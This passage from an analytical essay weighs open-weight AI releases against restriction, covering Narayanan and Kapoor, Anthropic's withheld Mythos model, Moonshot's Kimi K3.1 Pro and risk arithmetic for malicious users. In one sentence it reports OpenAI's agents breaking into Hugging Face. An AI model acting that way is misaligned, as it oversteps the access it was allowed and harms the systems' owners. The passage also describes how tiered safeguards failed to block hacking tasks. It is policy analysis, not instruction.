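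Artzi, who also works for Google DeepMind, finds self-interest on every side, including among academics, whose research depends on open models. An argument can be sound even if the person making it benefits from it, so the signatories' interests are more useful for noticing what they left out than for judging what they said. They ask the government to give start-ups and researchers access to computing power, invest in shared training data and tools, and avoid premature restrictions, but not to secure hospitals' computers or screen orders for synthetic DNA.

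### Narayanan and Kapoor's argument

Two Princeton computer scientists, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who do not sell chips, give the fuller argument. They wrote *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026) for the Knight First Amendment Institute in response to the journalist Derek Thompson. In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (2026), Thompson admired their earlier claim that AI is a "normal" technology, like electricity or the car, but doubted that the claim holds for AI's dangers. If it does not, governments might have to stop companies from selling products that are too dangerous.

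Narayanan and Kapoor judge how extraordinary a government intervention is by three features: whether it restricts people because of an expected harm that has not yet occurred, whether it burdens people who are not directly responsible for the harm, and whether it bypasses the usual lawmaking process, for example through an emergency declaration. An intervention with only one of these features may still be justified, but each additional feature raises the standard of proof. The forced withdrawal of Anthropic's models in June seems to have had all three, while a law that paid for hospitals to update their software would have none.

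The point about responsibility fits misuse much better than malfunction. If a swindler uses a chatbot to write letters, the developer is at most an accessory. But if an agent deletes a customer's files unprompted, the developer is the obvious party to hold responsible, and a rule that it must fix the agent before selling it puts the burden on the right company. Narayanan and Kapoor are writing about misuse here, so their argument does little to excuse a company that sells faulty systems.

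They also ask what it would take to stop dangerous AI from spreading. The usual model is the control of nuclear weapons, which has taken a treaty, an international inspectorate, decades of diplomacy and even military confrontation, and was enforceable only because a bomb needs enriched uranium. They think AI has no such bottleneck, because the main techniques are well known and rivals can match the leading models within months.

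Advanced chips look like a partial exception, since controls on them may slow the training of new models while doing little to stop existing ones from spreading. Amodei argues that China cannot build stronger models than America's without American chips. But a finished model is a file that anyone can copy. Chip controls do limit the spread somewhat, because no ordinary home computer could run a model as large as Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters, but plenty of companies can.

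If open models trail the best closed ones by only a few months, restricting the closed ones can delay the spread of their capabilities by a few months at most. The cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, seem to agree. In *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, Uren (2026) reads their joint warning of June 2026 as an admission that nobody can now limit AI's hacking abilities to well-meaning users. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that a short delay can help defenders who use it to prepare.

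A government that wanted to do more than delay the spread of AI would have to keep extending its controls. It would need to restrict open weights, then access to capable closed models, then perhaps the publication of research or the movement of researchers. As training gets cheaper, it would have more people to watch. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore ask supporters of restriction to state in advance where they would stop.

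Events since then partly support them. The White House's voluntary framework for testing models before release at first exempted open-weight models, according to Transformer's *A secret AI framework won’t work*. Within weeks, the administration planned to include open models once they matched the hacking ability of Anthropic's Mythos, according to Transformer's *America’s sloppiness could boost China’s AI race*. That expands the framework, but it also closes an odd gap, and testing a model is much less restrictive than banning it.

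Resilience, by contrast, relies on several defences. Someone with perfect instructions for a biological weapon still needs materials, equipment and practical skill, and society can put checks on each. If an attacker has to pass four independent checks, each of which stops half of those who reach it, one attacker in 16 gets through. If one check fails completely, one in eight does. A single barrier that stops 15 out of 16 attackers is just as effective until it fails, but then everyone gets through. In slides for the World Bank, Narayanan adds that restriction makes shocks more sudden.

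Real checks are not fully independent, because a good enough model could coach an attacker past several of them. The same arithmetic supports some restriction. If withholding the most dangerous models stopped half the attackers, it would be a fifth check, and only one in 32 would get through. Narayanan and Kapoor can reply that this check limits liberty far more than the others do and makes governments more likely to neglect those others. That is a reason not to rely on restriction alone, but it doesn't show that restriction is useless.

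The Knight Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (April 2025) recommends open releases as a source of resilience but concedes that they might make a superintelligent AI harder to control. It advises governments to proceed cautiously and be ready to change course, but with open weights a government can change course only for future releases. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* predicts that within two to ten years AI will begin improving itself so quickly that estimates of what it cannot do will stop mattering. Anyone who expects this should put much less trust in defences built at the speed of ordinary government.

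### Encryption, bomb recipes and bug-finding tools

Part of the case rests on the history of encryption, which scrambles messages so that only the intended reader can open them. In the 1990s the American government treated strong encryption as a danger to law enforcement. It restricted exports, proposed a "backdoor" for its own use and opened a criminal investigation into a programmer who had released encryption software. Court rulings and executive action eventually rolled back the restrictions, and online banking and shopping came to depend on encryption.

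Encryption resembles open-weight AI in that people could copy it across any border, and officials saw its harm more clearly than its benefit. But encryption mostly protects its users. It can hide a criminal's plans from the police, but it cannot write the plans or carry them out. A new AI model may also bring a wholly new kind of danger, which was unlikely with a new version of an encryption program.

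The debate over bomb-making instructions is closer to the worry about misuse. After the Oklahoma City bombing in 1995, Senator Dianne Feinstein introduced a bill whose first draft would have criminalised putting any such instructions on the internet. Congress eventually passed a narrower law covering people who knowingly help someone commit a crime. It did not affect chemistry teachers and librarians, and a similar rule for AI would leave most users alone.

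It would also spare a company that published a dangerous model without intending harm. A web page gives everyone the same text, while a chatbot can answer follow-up questions and work out why the first attempt failed. The worst case is also deadlier, since a pathogen could kill millions of people and the Oklahoma City bomb killed 168.

Automated bug-finding tools are the best of the three precedents. A "fuzzer", for example, feeds a program huge numbers of odd inputs until something breaks. Such tools have long found flaws on a scale no human can match, and anyone can download them. Defenders have gained a great deal from them, partly because they know their own systems better than intruders do. AI has continued this pattern to some extent. Mozilla used Anthropic's Mythos to find 271 vulnerabilities in its Firefox browser, according to the Cloud Security Alliance's *The "AI Vulnerability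 Storm"*, though only three were serious enough for separate entries in the standard public catalogue. But Anthropic had withheld Mythos from the public, so Mozilla's success is evidence for giving strong models to defenders and little evidence for or against giving them to everyone.

A fuzzer also leaves most of an attack to a skilled person, who has to work out how to exploit the flaw and then find something worth stealing. An AI agent can do much of that work itself. Narayanan and Kapoor admit that earlier transitions were rough, and recall a time when 15-year-olds could take down leading shopping sites. Software companies could repair that damage and send out a patch, but there is no comparable patch for people who have caught a new virus.

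The precedents also weaken the claim that enforcement must keep growing, because Congress narrowed the bomb-making bill and the government gave up most of its encryption controls. Narayanan and Kapoor mention one counterexample, in which terrorists' use of dynamite helped to expand the FBI's surveillance.

### The moral case against withholding

Withholding AI also harms people, such as a patient who dies of an illness that a chatbot would have caught. The number of people harmed this way depends on how much AI actually helps its users, but a fair comparison has to include them.

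However, the argument from liberty is mainly an argument against bans, and it does not give a developer a reason to publish a model that the developer itself thinks dangerous. A company that keeps its weights private declines to give people something they usually have no right to, whereas a government that bans the weights stops a willing giver from helping a willing recipient. Similarly, walking past someone who is drowning may be wrong, but stopping somebody else from throwing a rope is harder to justify.

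In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor add that a government in a liberal society needs better grounds for restricting its citizens than a disputed belief that many of them could sensibly refuse to share. Predictions of an AI catastrophe are controversial, but so is the prediction that society's defences will hold, which people endangered by a release could reasonably reject.

Restrictions also burden many people for the acts of a few. Suppose a million people download a model and ten of them mean harm. A ban takes the model away from 999,990 people who have done nothing wrong. Societies often accept this kind of burden, as when every airline passenger walks through a scanner. It is easier to accept if each person loses little and the ten could do something terrible. A ban may be a small burden compared with the harm if they could start a pandemic, but it is absurd if they only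 want to write spam.

The ban also has to work, and *Is Open-Source AI Really the Dangerous Path?* (Krikorian, 2026) argues that it would not. Krikorian, the technology chief of Mozilla, which signed the letter, observes that a developer can cut off only its own customers, and that many of the companies that publish strong open models are beyond the US government's reach. A terrorist can open an account like anyone else, so the claim that dangerous people were never customers goes too far. But if the ten can download an equally good model from abroad, everyone else loses theirs with no gain in safety.

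Restrictions on AI sometimes hurt defenders. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, the largest site for sharing open models. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), its staff wanted to use AI to reconstruct the attack from more than 17,000 recorded events. They first tried commercial models, whose safeguards blocked the work because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The staff then ran GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, on their own machines and did in hours what would usually have taken days.

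A ban on Chinese open models would have removed the tool that worked, and it would not have prevented the attack, which began inside a closed American developer. Even Hugging Face, whose business depends on open models, did not treat the episode as an argument against safeguards on hosted models. Developers could solve part of the problem by verifying defenders' identities and giving them fuller access. But a small clinic would need to arrange this before an attack, and it may not know it is a target.

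### Whether governments will build the defences

Narayanan and Kapoor concede that governments have been poor at resilience. It requires legislators to find money, agencies to cooperate and thousands of schools, hospitals and power companies to act on what they learn, which takes much longer than a president ordering a company to withdraw a model. Decades of added procedure have left the American government bad at this kind of work. By May 2026, Narayanan and Kapoor had seen no concrete federal action even on measures that people who disagree about AI all want, such as audits or legal protection for safety researchers.

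The case for wide access relies on defences that mostly do not exist yet, which is a serious problem for it. Model weights are public within a day, while a hospital may take years to replace its old computers. If the defences never come, people get the access and the risk without the protection. Supporters could answer this objection by proposing that developers publish a more dangerous kind of model only after certain defences are in place.

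Incompetence also hampers efforts to restrict access. The White House's testing framework applies to models with "state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks", but neither term is clearly defined, according to Transformer. Still, a clumsy restriction may delay an attack, which an unfunded defence would not do.

Another difficulty is who pays. Narayanan and Kapoor see it as an advantage that resilience imposes no costs on AI companies, but this leaves schools, hospitals and taxpayers to pay for protection against those companies' products. Narayanan and Kapoor have suggested elsewhere that AI companies be taxed to support journalism and the arts, and a similar tax could pay for security upgrades and disease surveillance.

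### Countries with weak public services

Many poorer countries could not build such defences soon even if their governments made them a priority. Detecting a new disease takes laboratories, and containing it takes clinics, vaccines and reliable supplies. Recovering from an attack on the electricity grid takes people who know how to restart it. Poor electricity supply, a shortage of skills and weak institutions already slow the spread of AI in these countries, and they also make resilience harder to build.

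Some defences are easy to share between countries. When a company fixes a flaw in a phone's software, an owner in Malawi can install the update as easily as one in Munich, if the phone is recent enough and the owner can afford the data. Countries can also buy protection from foreign firms, though they then depend on those firms. Trained nurses and working water supplies can't be distributed like software updates. Places with few connected computers have fewer targets for hackers, but this doesn't protect them from a pandemic.

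India, which has far more technical capacity than most poorer countries, has debated how to respond to Mythos. *The Making of a Mythos*, from MP-IDSA, a defence institute in New Delhi, warns of unequal access to Mythos and urges India to modernise or replace the old systems in its critical infrastructure. *The fear around Mythos is also self-serving AI hype* argues that India should not plead with the United States for access, because that would give up control over its own defences. It cites the security firm Aisle, which reproduced many of the published Mythos findings with smaller and cheaper open-weight models. On this view, a ban on open models would leave poorer countries with fewer tools of their own against the same attackers.

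That is a good argument for models that help defenders find and repair flaws. It is much weaker for a model whose main new ability is to help someone make a pathogen, since a country without laboratories gains little from the model and would suffer badly in an outbreak. A developer cannot limit released weights to countries that are ready for them, as it can with a chat service, so it has to consider whether the least protected countries could withstand the model's misuse, even if the United States could.

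## The case for holding back only the most dangerous systems

Few people would apply the same rules to a chatbot that explains crop diseases and a model that can help someone build a virus. The intermediate view is that anyone should be free to spread the great majority of AI systems, but developers or governments should test, delay or restrict the few that could help cause a catastrophe. Supporters accept most of the case for wide access, but they think it fails for the most dangerous models because nobody can take back published weights and building a defence takes much longer than downloading a model.

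Holding back the most dangerous systems works only if somebody recognises a dangerous model before its release and keeps it from the public long enough for defenders to prepare, and if defenders use that time well.

### Testing instead of a ban

In his July 2026 reply to the open-weights letter, Dario Amodei wrote that Anthropic had never advocated a ban on open-weight models. He thinks that forbidding American businesses to use Chinese models would do nothing about terrorists and criminals, since they rarely operate as legitimate American businesses. He wants every sufficiently capable model, open or closed, to be tested for risks from cyberattacks, biological weapons and misalignment, and he wants the tests to be mandatory. He also welcomes proposals to exempt weaker models, such as those from start-ups and universities.

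The same test result can justify different decisions about open and closed models. If a model turns out to give novices real help with a pathogen, its developer can repair or withdraw it only if it is closed. A sensible regulator would therefore demand a wider margin of safety for an open release.

Anthropic sells access to closed models, so it has a commercial interest in this debate. Kimi K3 cost a fraction as much as the American models it rivalled, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban*. Critics, including the White House adviser David Sacks, accused Anthropic of using safety to protect its business. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's CEO, conceded that a ban on open-weight models would shield American developers from competition but denied that this had ever been his goal.

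His opposition to a ban counts in his favour, but the measures he supports would help Anthropic. He wants to keep advanced chips out of China, mainly because he fears what authoritarian governments would do with powerful AI. He also wants to stop large-scale "distillation", in which a company trains its model on the outputs of a stronger one. Both measures would slow some of Anthropic's cheapest competitors. Mandatory tests are also easier for a company that already runs them. These advantages are a good reason for someone other than the developers to write and run the tests, though they don't make testing a bad idea.

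### A red line for biological weapons

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt, former head of Google, and Alexandr Wang, founder of the data company Scale AI, propose a stricter rule for the worst case. They want an international agreement that nobody will publish the weights of a model equivalent to an expert virologist. They compare such weights to a "cookbook" for biological weapons, which terrorists could use indefinitely once it became public.

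Virologists could still use the model through a closed service, after the developer had checked who they were and why they needed it. Laboratories already go through similar checks to obtain dangerous pathogens. Governments would test the safeguards themselves, partly because much of the knowledge about weapons of mass destruction is classified.

Amodei would let tests show whether an open model is too dangerous, whereas Hendrycks and colleagues would decide in advance that no model above a certain level may be open. A company about to launch a product would find it harder to argue its way around a fixed rule. But someone has to define an expert-level virologist. According to the Institute for Progress, a think tank in Washington, today's models already do significantly better than human virologists on questions about fixing failed laboratory procedures. Some models are therefore already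 above the limit if the definition covers only that kind of knowledge, but not if it also includes skilled hands and the judgement to run a long project.

Hendrycks and colleagues do not expect companies to keep their model weights from the most capable foreign spies. They think the attempt would take years and drive away the foreign researchers American companies depend on. They would settle for security that stops terrorists and disgruntled employees. A rival government may therefore obtain even a model that its developer never releases.

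### Adaptation buffers

Other supporters of restraint doubt that anyone can withhold a capability permanently. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, the policy researcher Helen Toner distinguishes between controlling the frontier, meaning the most advanced models at any given time, and controlling a fixed capability, such as the ability to help a novice make smallpox. Only a few organisations can afford to train frontier models, so a government can keep track of them, but a fixed capability becomes cheaper to reproduce every year.

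*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) reports that training GPT-3 took at least $4.6 million of computing in 2020, and that two years later another company offered the same performance for a tenth of the price. If a dangerous model cost $1 billion to train and the price kept falling at that rate, it would cost $1 million after six years. Toner compares this to a world in which bombs need less and less uranium, until the traces in ordinary soil are enough and inspectors have to watch everyone with a large garden.

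Toner concludes that society should treat the time between a capability's first appearance in a leading model and its wide availability as an "adaptation buffer". During this period, people know what attackers will soon be able to do and can prepare. For example, hospitals can replace old software, and governments can require companies that make DNA to screen orders.

Toner thinks developers can lengthen the buffer by delaying open releases, and researchers can lengthen it by forecasting dangerous capabilities earlier, so that preparation starts sooner. Some companies already run trials to see how much their models help people with the steps of making a biological weapon. When she wrote, she thought such evidence showed that the buffer for known pathogens had already begun.

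She disagrees with Hendrycks and colleagues partly about how long restraint can last. She notes that many people who call for "nonproliferation" say when pressed that they want a delay of a year or two, which is close to her own view. A red line on virology models could be worth having even if it held for only five years, provided that governments used that time to build vaccine factories.

Toner does not promise that adaptation will succeed. She would be pessimistic if several new threats arrived within a few years, along with economic and political turmoil. She also limits the argument to misuse. People have long experience adapting to weapons in the wrong hands, but none adapting to machines more capable than themselves.

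### Avoiding, defending against and remedying harm

Bernardi and colleagues offer a way to plan what to do during the buffer by dividing the path to harm into five stages: someone develops a capability, it spreads, someone uses it dangerously, the use causes an initial harm, and that harm has wider effects. Restricting a model acts on development or spread, and adaptation acts on the later stages.

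In one of their examples, a criminal uses AI to write convincing personal emails to the staff of an arms manufacturer, hoping somebody will reveal a password. The company can help *avoid* the attack by making its employees' names and addresses harder to find, and the police can deter it by catching people who try. If the emails arrive anyway, the company can *defend* itself with staff training, automatic warnings and a rule that nobody opens secret files without a colleague's approval.

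Suppose the criminal still gets the plans for a weapon and sells them to a foreign government. The company can *remedy* some of the damage if it has put false documents among the real ones, because the buyer won't know which to trust. The company's government can also discourage engineers from working for the buyer, which may need their experience to understand the plans.

The framework also suggests which models to hold back. An email-writing model does not need to stay private, because people can do something useful at each of the three steps. There is more reason to hold back a model that helps someone make a new pathogen. Checks on DNA orders may stop some attackers, but Amodei expects defence against a pandemic virus to take years even in the best case, and any remedy would come too late for people who had already died. On this approach, a developer would consider both how capable a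 model was and how much harm people could still prevent after its release.

### Claude Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model much better at hacking than its predecessors, but did not release it to the public. It gave about 50 organisations access so that they could repair their software before attackers had anything similar. This programme, Project Glasswing, is an example of selective release, which means giving a dangerous capability first, or only, to chosen users such as defenders. Anthropic explained in a May update, *Project Glasswing* (2026), that no developer, including itself, had safeguards strong enough to prevent misuse of such a model.

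After a month, the partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, including 400 at the internet company Cloudflare. Anthropic also scanned over 1,000 open-source projects. In a security library that billions of devices use, Mythos found a flaw that would have let an attacker set up a perfect copy of a bank's website. The library's developers have since fixed it. By October, Anthropic had counted at least 129,000 verified flaws from April to July, according to The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026).

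Repairs have gone much more slowly, at least where outsiders can count them. *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), an analysis by the security company VulnCheck, compares Anthropic's public records for open-source software in September and November. In those eight weeks, the number of findings rose by nearly 12,000, to 37,966, while the number marked as fixed rose by 15, to 217.

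Maintainers had fixed only 0.6% of the flaws found, but Anthropic had not yet told them about most of those flaws. Figures in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) imply that Anthropic had reported about 5,100, so maintainers had fixed roughly 4% of the flaws they knew about. The real share is probably higher, because people sometimes fix flaws without announcing it. *Glasswing* (Cornelißen, 2026) points out that outsiders also cannot see what partners such as Microsoft and Cisco quietly fix in their own products.

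Companies that control their own code seem to do much better. Business customers used Claude Opus 4.7, a weaker model already on sale, to patch over 2,100 flaws in three weeks. Open-source maintainers are often volunteers, and some asked Anthropic to send its reports more slowly. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used data-transfer tool curl, received 45 reports. Of the first 34 he assessed, 19 did not describe vulnerabilities.

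VulnCheck also found that attackers had exploited only two of the 442 catalogued flaws that it could trace to Anthropic, and took this as a sign that the company had exaggerated the danger. But attacks could also be rare because defenders got to the flaws first, or because attackers without a model like Mythos had not found them yet.

### Kimi K3.1 Pro

Moonshot, the Chinese company behind Kimi K3, tried to make an open model less dangerous before publishing it by removing material about cyberattacks from its training data and simulated training tasks. In October 2026 it introduced the model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, which it considers its most capable open-weight model, according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026).

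Moonshot tested the result by having the model find and exploit software flaws in a controlled setting. InternetUA's *Щоб не озброїти хакерів* (2026) reports that K3.1 Pro scored 81%, against 90.5% for a version without the removal. The previous model had scored 33% (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*). The removal therefore reduced the increase from 57.5 points to 48, or by about a sixth, and the public still got a model far better at hacking than the previous one.

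One likely reason is that hacking draws on ordinary programming skill, which Moonshot wanted the model to keep. Someone who understands how a program handles a password already knows much of what they need to know to steal one. People can also retrain the published model on hacking material, though Bernardi and colleagues count removing knowledge among the safeguards that are harder to undo.

The removal does not seem to have hurt the model much in other ways. In early December, K3.1 Pro led the open-weight models on an index of overall performance, according to Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026). So other developers could probably do the same without losing many customers.

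Moonshot said it aimed not to publish weights that would extend the absolute limit of cyber capability. This promise is weaker than it sounds. If the limit includes closed models, a company could keep this promise and still publish a model that matches Mythos, which would give everyone an ability that only selected defenders had before. And whenever a careless developer raised the limit, every other developer could publish models up to the new limit.

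### Withheld weaknesses in cryptography

Developers can also hold back what a model has discovered. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced in a joint statement (Anthropic, 2026) that, while testing unreleased models, they had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They told the American government first, and they are keeping their methods secret. They do not consider the weaknesses an immediate threat to the public.

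The weaknesses are in the mathematics, so no single company can fix them with a patch. Everyone who uses the affected methods has to move to newer "post-quantum" standards, which rest on different mathematics. Anthropic and OpenAI had planned to finish moving several years from now, but now aim to finish in the first half of 2027. Organisations with fewer engineers will presumably take longer.

Secrecy harms defenders less here than it would have in Glasswing. A programmer who repairs a browser has to know where the flaw is, but a bank can switch to a new standard without knowing what is wrong with the old one. Rivals learned from the announcement that there was something to find, but without it few organisations would have hurried to switch. The companies are also withholding the exact dates of their discoveries, so outsiders cannot judge whether they gave the warning soon enough.

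### How much time restraint buys

Holding back a model gives defenders a head start only until someone else releases an equivalent. On 2 June, Anthropic wrote in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that it expected many other developers to have models like Mythos within six to 12 months. That would give defenders roughly eight to 14 months from the announcement of Mythos in April. In July, Amodei said distillation could bring Chinese developers within "a few months" of the American frontier. Kimi K3 came close to that frontier about three months after the Mythos announcement.

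These estimates differ partly because they measure different things. Kimi K3 was close to the best models overall, but Moonshot's hacking score rose from 33% to 81% with the next release. A developer can therefore lag in one dangerous skill and close much of the gap in a single release. Governments that plan around the average gap between open and closed models could have much less time than they expect.

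Anthropic also held back from a general release only briefly. On 2 June it wrote that neither it nor, as far as it knew, any other developer had built strong enough safeguards for one. A week later it released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model (*Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, June 2026). Fable 5 was a closed model, so Anthropic could still withdraw it, but the sequence shows how quickly a developer's judgement about its own safeguards can change.

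The value of a delay depends on what defenders can do with it. A large company with its own engineers can use a month to fix hundreds of flaws, but another month would do little for a volunteer with no time to read reports of them. At the pace of fixes VulnCheck counted in the autumn, open-source maintainers would need about half a century to deal with the flaws Anthropic had already reported, though the true pace is surely faster. Paying more people to check and repair open-source software might make everyone safer than a longer delay would.

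Biology is a harder case, because if preparing for a new virus takes several years, a head start of eight to 14 months is too short, however well governments use it. No single developer can provide a long enough delay, because its rivals will catch up first. This is the strongest reason to want an international rule for models that help people make pathogens, even if voluntary delays are good enough for most other models.

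### Slowing research while spreading existing benefits

Defenders also lose time if the frontier moves faster. On 28 July 2026, over 1,300 employees of AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. As Willison reports, they asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They were worried that AI systems that do AI research would speed up the creation of their successors. In the most worrying scenarios that IFP considers, jumps as large as Mythos arrive every week or even every day, so nobody could prepare for one before the next arrived.

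IFP responded to the letter with a plan to slow such research without slowing the spread of AI. Experts would specify which kinds of automated research are likely to pose severe risks and set thresholds for them. If companies crossed a threshold, the government would encourage them to move staff and computing power to other work. They could serve more users with existing models, build applications such as AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, or work on safety and public defences. IFP wanted governments to prepare for a slowdown, but did not think that the automation of AI research already justified one.

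This plan treats developing AI and spreading it as separate choices. Hospitals would keep their AI tools and might get better ones, because chips now used for experiments could run medical software instead. The plan also avoids Toner's objection about fixed capabilities, since it targets the few companies with enough computing power to work at the frontier. IFP adds that any measure should be cheap, or useful for other reasons, in case the danger turns out to be small.

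But a company that shifts its chips to serving paying customers also earns more money, which it can spend on research once the limits are lifted. Governments would also need to verify what companies were doing inside their data centres, since rival countries would otherwise have little reason to trust each other. IFP therefore recommends a large programme to develop ways of doing this. And if the existing systems are faulty, the plan would put them into more workplaces.

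### Who sets the threshold

Anthropic decided by itself that Mythos was too dangerous to release publicly, and it chose who could use it. In June it added about 150 organisations from more than 15 countries. It estimated that a major attack on most partners could affect over 100 million people. About 200 organisations had Mythos at that point, but Anthropic wrote in the same announcement that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced tools. If a company first gives access to organisations where an attack could harm the most people, small clinics and poor countries will get it last.

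By October, Anthropic was offering vetted security teams three levels of access. In a hacking test of Claude Opus 5.5, the company's safeguards blocked all 50 tasks for ordinary users and 46 for users with the most basic defensive access. At the next level, which The Hacker News describes as being for authorised attacks on a client's own systems, the safeguards blocked none. The model completed 34 of the tasks, as many as it did without safeguards. If a criminal gets through the vetting for this level, the safeguards offer hardly any further protection.

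IFP proposes that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, an American government body, draft the thresholds for automated research, with a budget of at least $84 million a year. The center would consult AI companies, chipmakers such as Nvidia and independent testers. Unlike Anthropic, a government is accountable to voters. But AI companies know far more about their models than officials do, and most of those consulted would earn more if the thresholds were lenient. An American agency also has no authority over Moonshot.

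A threshold for holding back AI models would be better based on the harm people could do with a model today, given existing defences, than on a test score. It would rise as those defences improved. A test score is convenient, but it would be hard to explain why a model that scores 81% is safe to publish and one that scores 90.5% is not. The threshold would also need a margin for error. Toner warns that somebody may discover a technique that suddenly makes already published models much better at hacking, and no test before release can measure that.

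### Whether one developer's restraint matters

Suppose five companies can build an equally dangerous model, and each has an 80% chance of holding it back for a year. If they decide independently, there is only a 33% chance that all five hold back. One company's restraint changes the outcome only if the other four also hold back, which has a 41% chance of happening. That is a good reason for restraint if the model could start a pandemic. But with 20 companies, the chance that the other 19 hold back is about 1%. Voluntary restraint therefore works best early, while few developers have the capability.

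Developers watch each other. Moonshot reduced its model's hacking skills six months after Anthropic withheld Mythos. Earlier that month, China had proposed banning exports of technology that uses AI to generate malware and restricting exports of tools that automatically find software flaws, according to InternetUA. It is not clear that Anthropic's example influenced either decision. The Chinese proposal cites the danger to critical infrastructure and the defence industry, which is reason enough to propose the restrictions. Restraint based on self-interest may also last longer, because it doesn't require rivals to trust each other.

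The cryptography case shows that restraint can still help when rivals are close behind. Two companies found such weaknesses separately, so a third might too, and Anthropic and OpenAI themselves warned that "American labs are not the only research labs". Keeping their methods secret cannot prevent that discovery, but it can give banks and governments time to change their systems first, though only if they hear the warning early enough and act on it.

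## Deliberate misuse: whether attackers or defenders gain more

Hospital staff can use a model that finds flaws in the hospital's software, but so can someone who wants to extort money from the hospital. The offence-defence balance is whether a capability, once widely available, helps attackers or defenders more. It varies between capabilities, and people can shift it. Bengio and colleagues note, for example, that organisations in critical sectors struggle to adopt AI security tools because there is no standard way to check that the tools are reliable. Criminals don't need that assurance, because a tool that fails half the time is still useful to them.

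Even a capability that mostly helps defenders can be too dangerous to spread if one successful attack could kill millions of people. So the number of people who might attempt such an attack also matters.

### How the danger grows with the number of users

Suppose that one user in 10,000 is malicious, and that each malicious user has a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe with a model's help. If there are m malicious users and each succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one catastrophe is

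1 − (1 − p)^m.

The last column of the table assumes that better defences cut each attacker's chance tenfold, to 0.1%.

| Users | Malicious users | Chance of a catastrophe | With better defences |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 10 | 9.6% | 1.0% |
| 1 million | 100 | 63.4% | 9.5% |
| 10 million | 1,000 | over 99.9% | 63.2% |

Defences that are ten times better offset about a tenfold increase in users. To bring the risk for 10 million users back down to 10%, defences would have to cut each attacker's chance of success about 95-fold.

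These invented numbers cannot describe the models people use today. Roughly a billion people use AI, so if one in 10,000 were malicious, there would be 100,000 malicious users. If each had a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe, there would have been about 1,000 catastrophes, but none has happened. If there are 100,000 such people, their average chance of success is probably below 0.003%. That is reassuring about existing models, but a more capable model could raise the chance.

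The calculation also makes three assumptions that critics can reject. One is that the attempts are independent, but attackers who use the same model may all fail for the same reason. Suppose there is a 90% chance that the model's advice contains a mistake that ruins every attempt, and a 10% chance that the advice works and gives each attacker a one-in-ten chance of success. Each attacker's average chance of success is still 1%, but the chance of a catastrophe is only 10% with 1,000 attackers and 6.5% with ten. Limiting the number of users then achieves little compared with finding out whether the advice works.

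The second assumption is that all attackers are equally skilled. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, criticises developers for often not saying which attackers they have in mind. He proposes describing attackers by their technical skill, knowledge of the field, organisation, infrastructure, money and time. If ten of the 1,000 attackers are trained and each has a 50% chance of success, while the other 990 each have a 0.5% chance, the average is again about 1%. But a defence that stopped every novice would still leave a 99.9% chance of catastrophe. The ten trained attackers are also the most likely to have found a capable model already, so giving another million users access might add very little danger.

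Third, the calculation assumes that defences never improve. In their Knight Institute essay, Narayanan and Kapoor recall that after the first internet worms, software makers improved browsers, tested their code automatically and paid people to report flaws. If defenders learned enough from every hundred attempts to halve later attackers' chances of success, the total risk would level off at about 87%, however many attackers followed. This learning works best if the early attempts are survivable.

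### Marginal risk and its baseline

Some attackers would succeed without AI, so developers of open-weight models often estimate only the marginal risk of a release, meaning the risk it adds. Bengio and colleagues warn that small additions that each seem acceptable can accumulate over successive releases into a large increase. Suppose each new model makes a catastrophe 5% more likely than it was before that release. Every developer can truthfully say that its release changes little, but the likelihood of a catastrophe nearly doubles after 14 releases and more than quadruples after 30.

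Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) shows how this can happen. The company compared Beam, its first open-weight model, with 12 other open models, including Kimi K3, before releasing it in November 2026. It rated Beam's effect on biological weapons as "Limited", meaning that the model does not materially expand the threat relative to comparable open-weight models. On a test of practical knowledge about dangerous human pathogens, all 13 models scored between 48.3% and 61%, above the expert benchmark of 31%, and Beam scored highest.

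For a single release this reasoning is sound. An attacker who couldn't get Beam could use GLM-5.2, which scored 60.7%. But the next developer's baseline now includes Beam, and nobody in this process checks whether the models together have become too dangerous. A regulator could check this by measuring every model against a fixed starting point, such as what people can do with the internet alone. If the total danger were too high, though, blocking one more model would not reduce it.

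### Cyberattacks and biological attacks

Arguments about the offence-defence balance often move between computer viruses and biological ones, which differ in ways that matter here.

| | Cyberattack | Biological attack |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of repair | Days for a good patch, sometimes years until everyone installs it | Months or years to develop, make and distribute a vaccine |
| Cost of defence | Cheap to copy once written, expensive for old systems | Laboratories, stockpiles and clinics in every region |
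| Physical bottlenecks | Almost none | Materials, equipment and laboratory skill |
| Attackers needed for a catastrophe | Usually many, unless one flaw affects a widely shared system | One, if the pathogen spreads from person to person |

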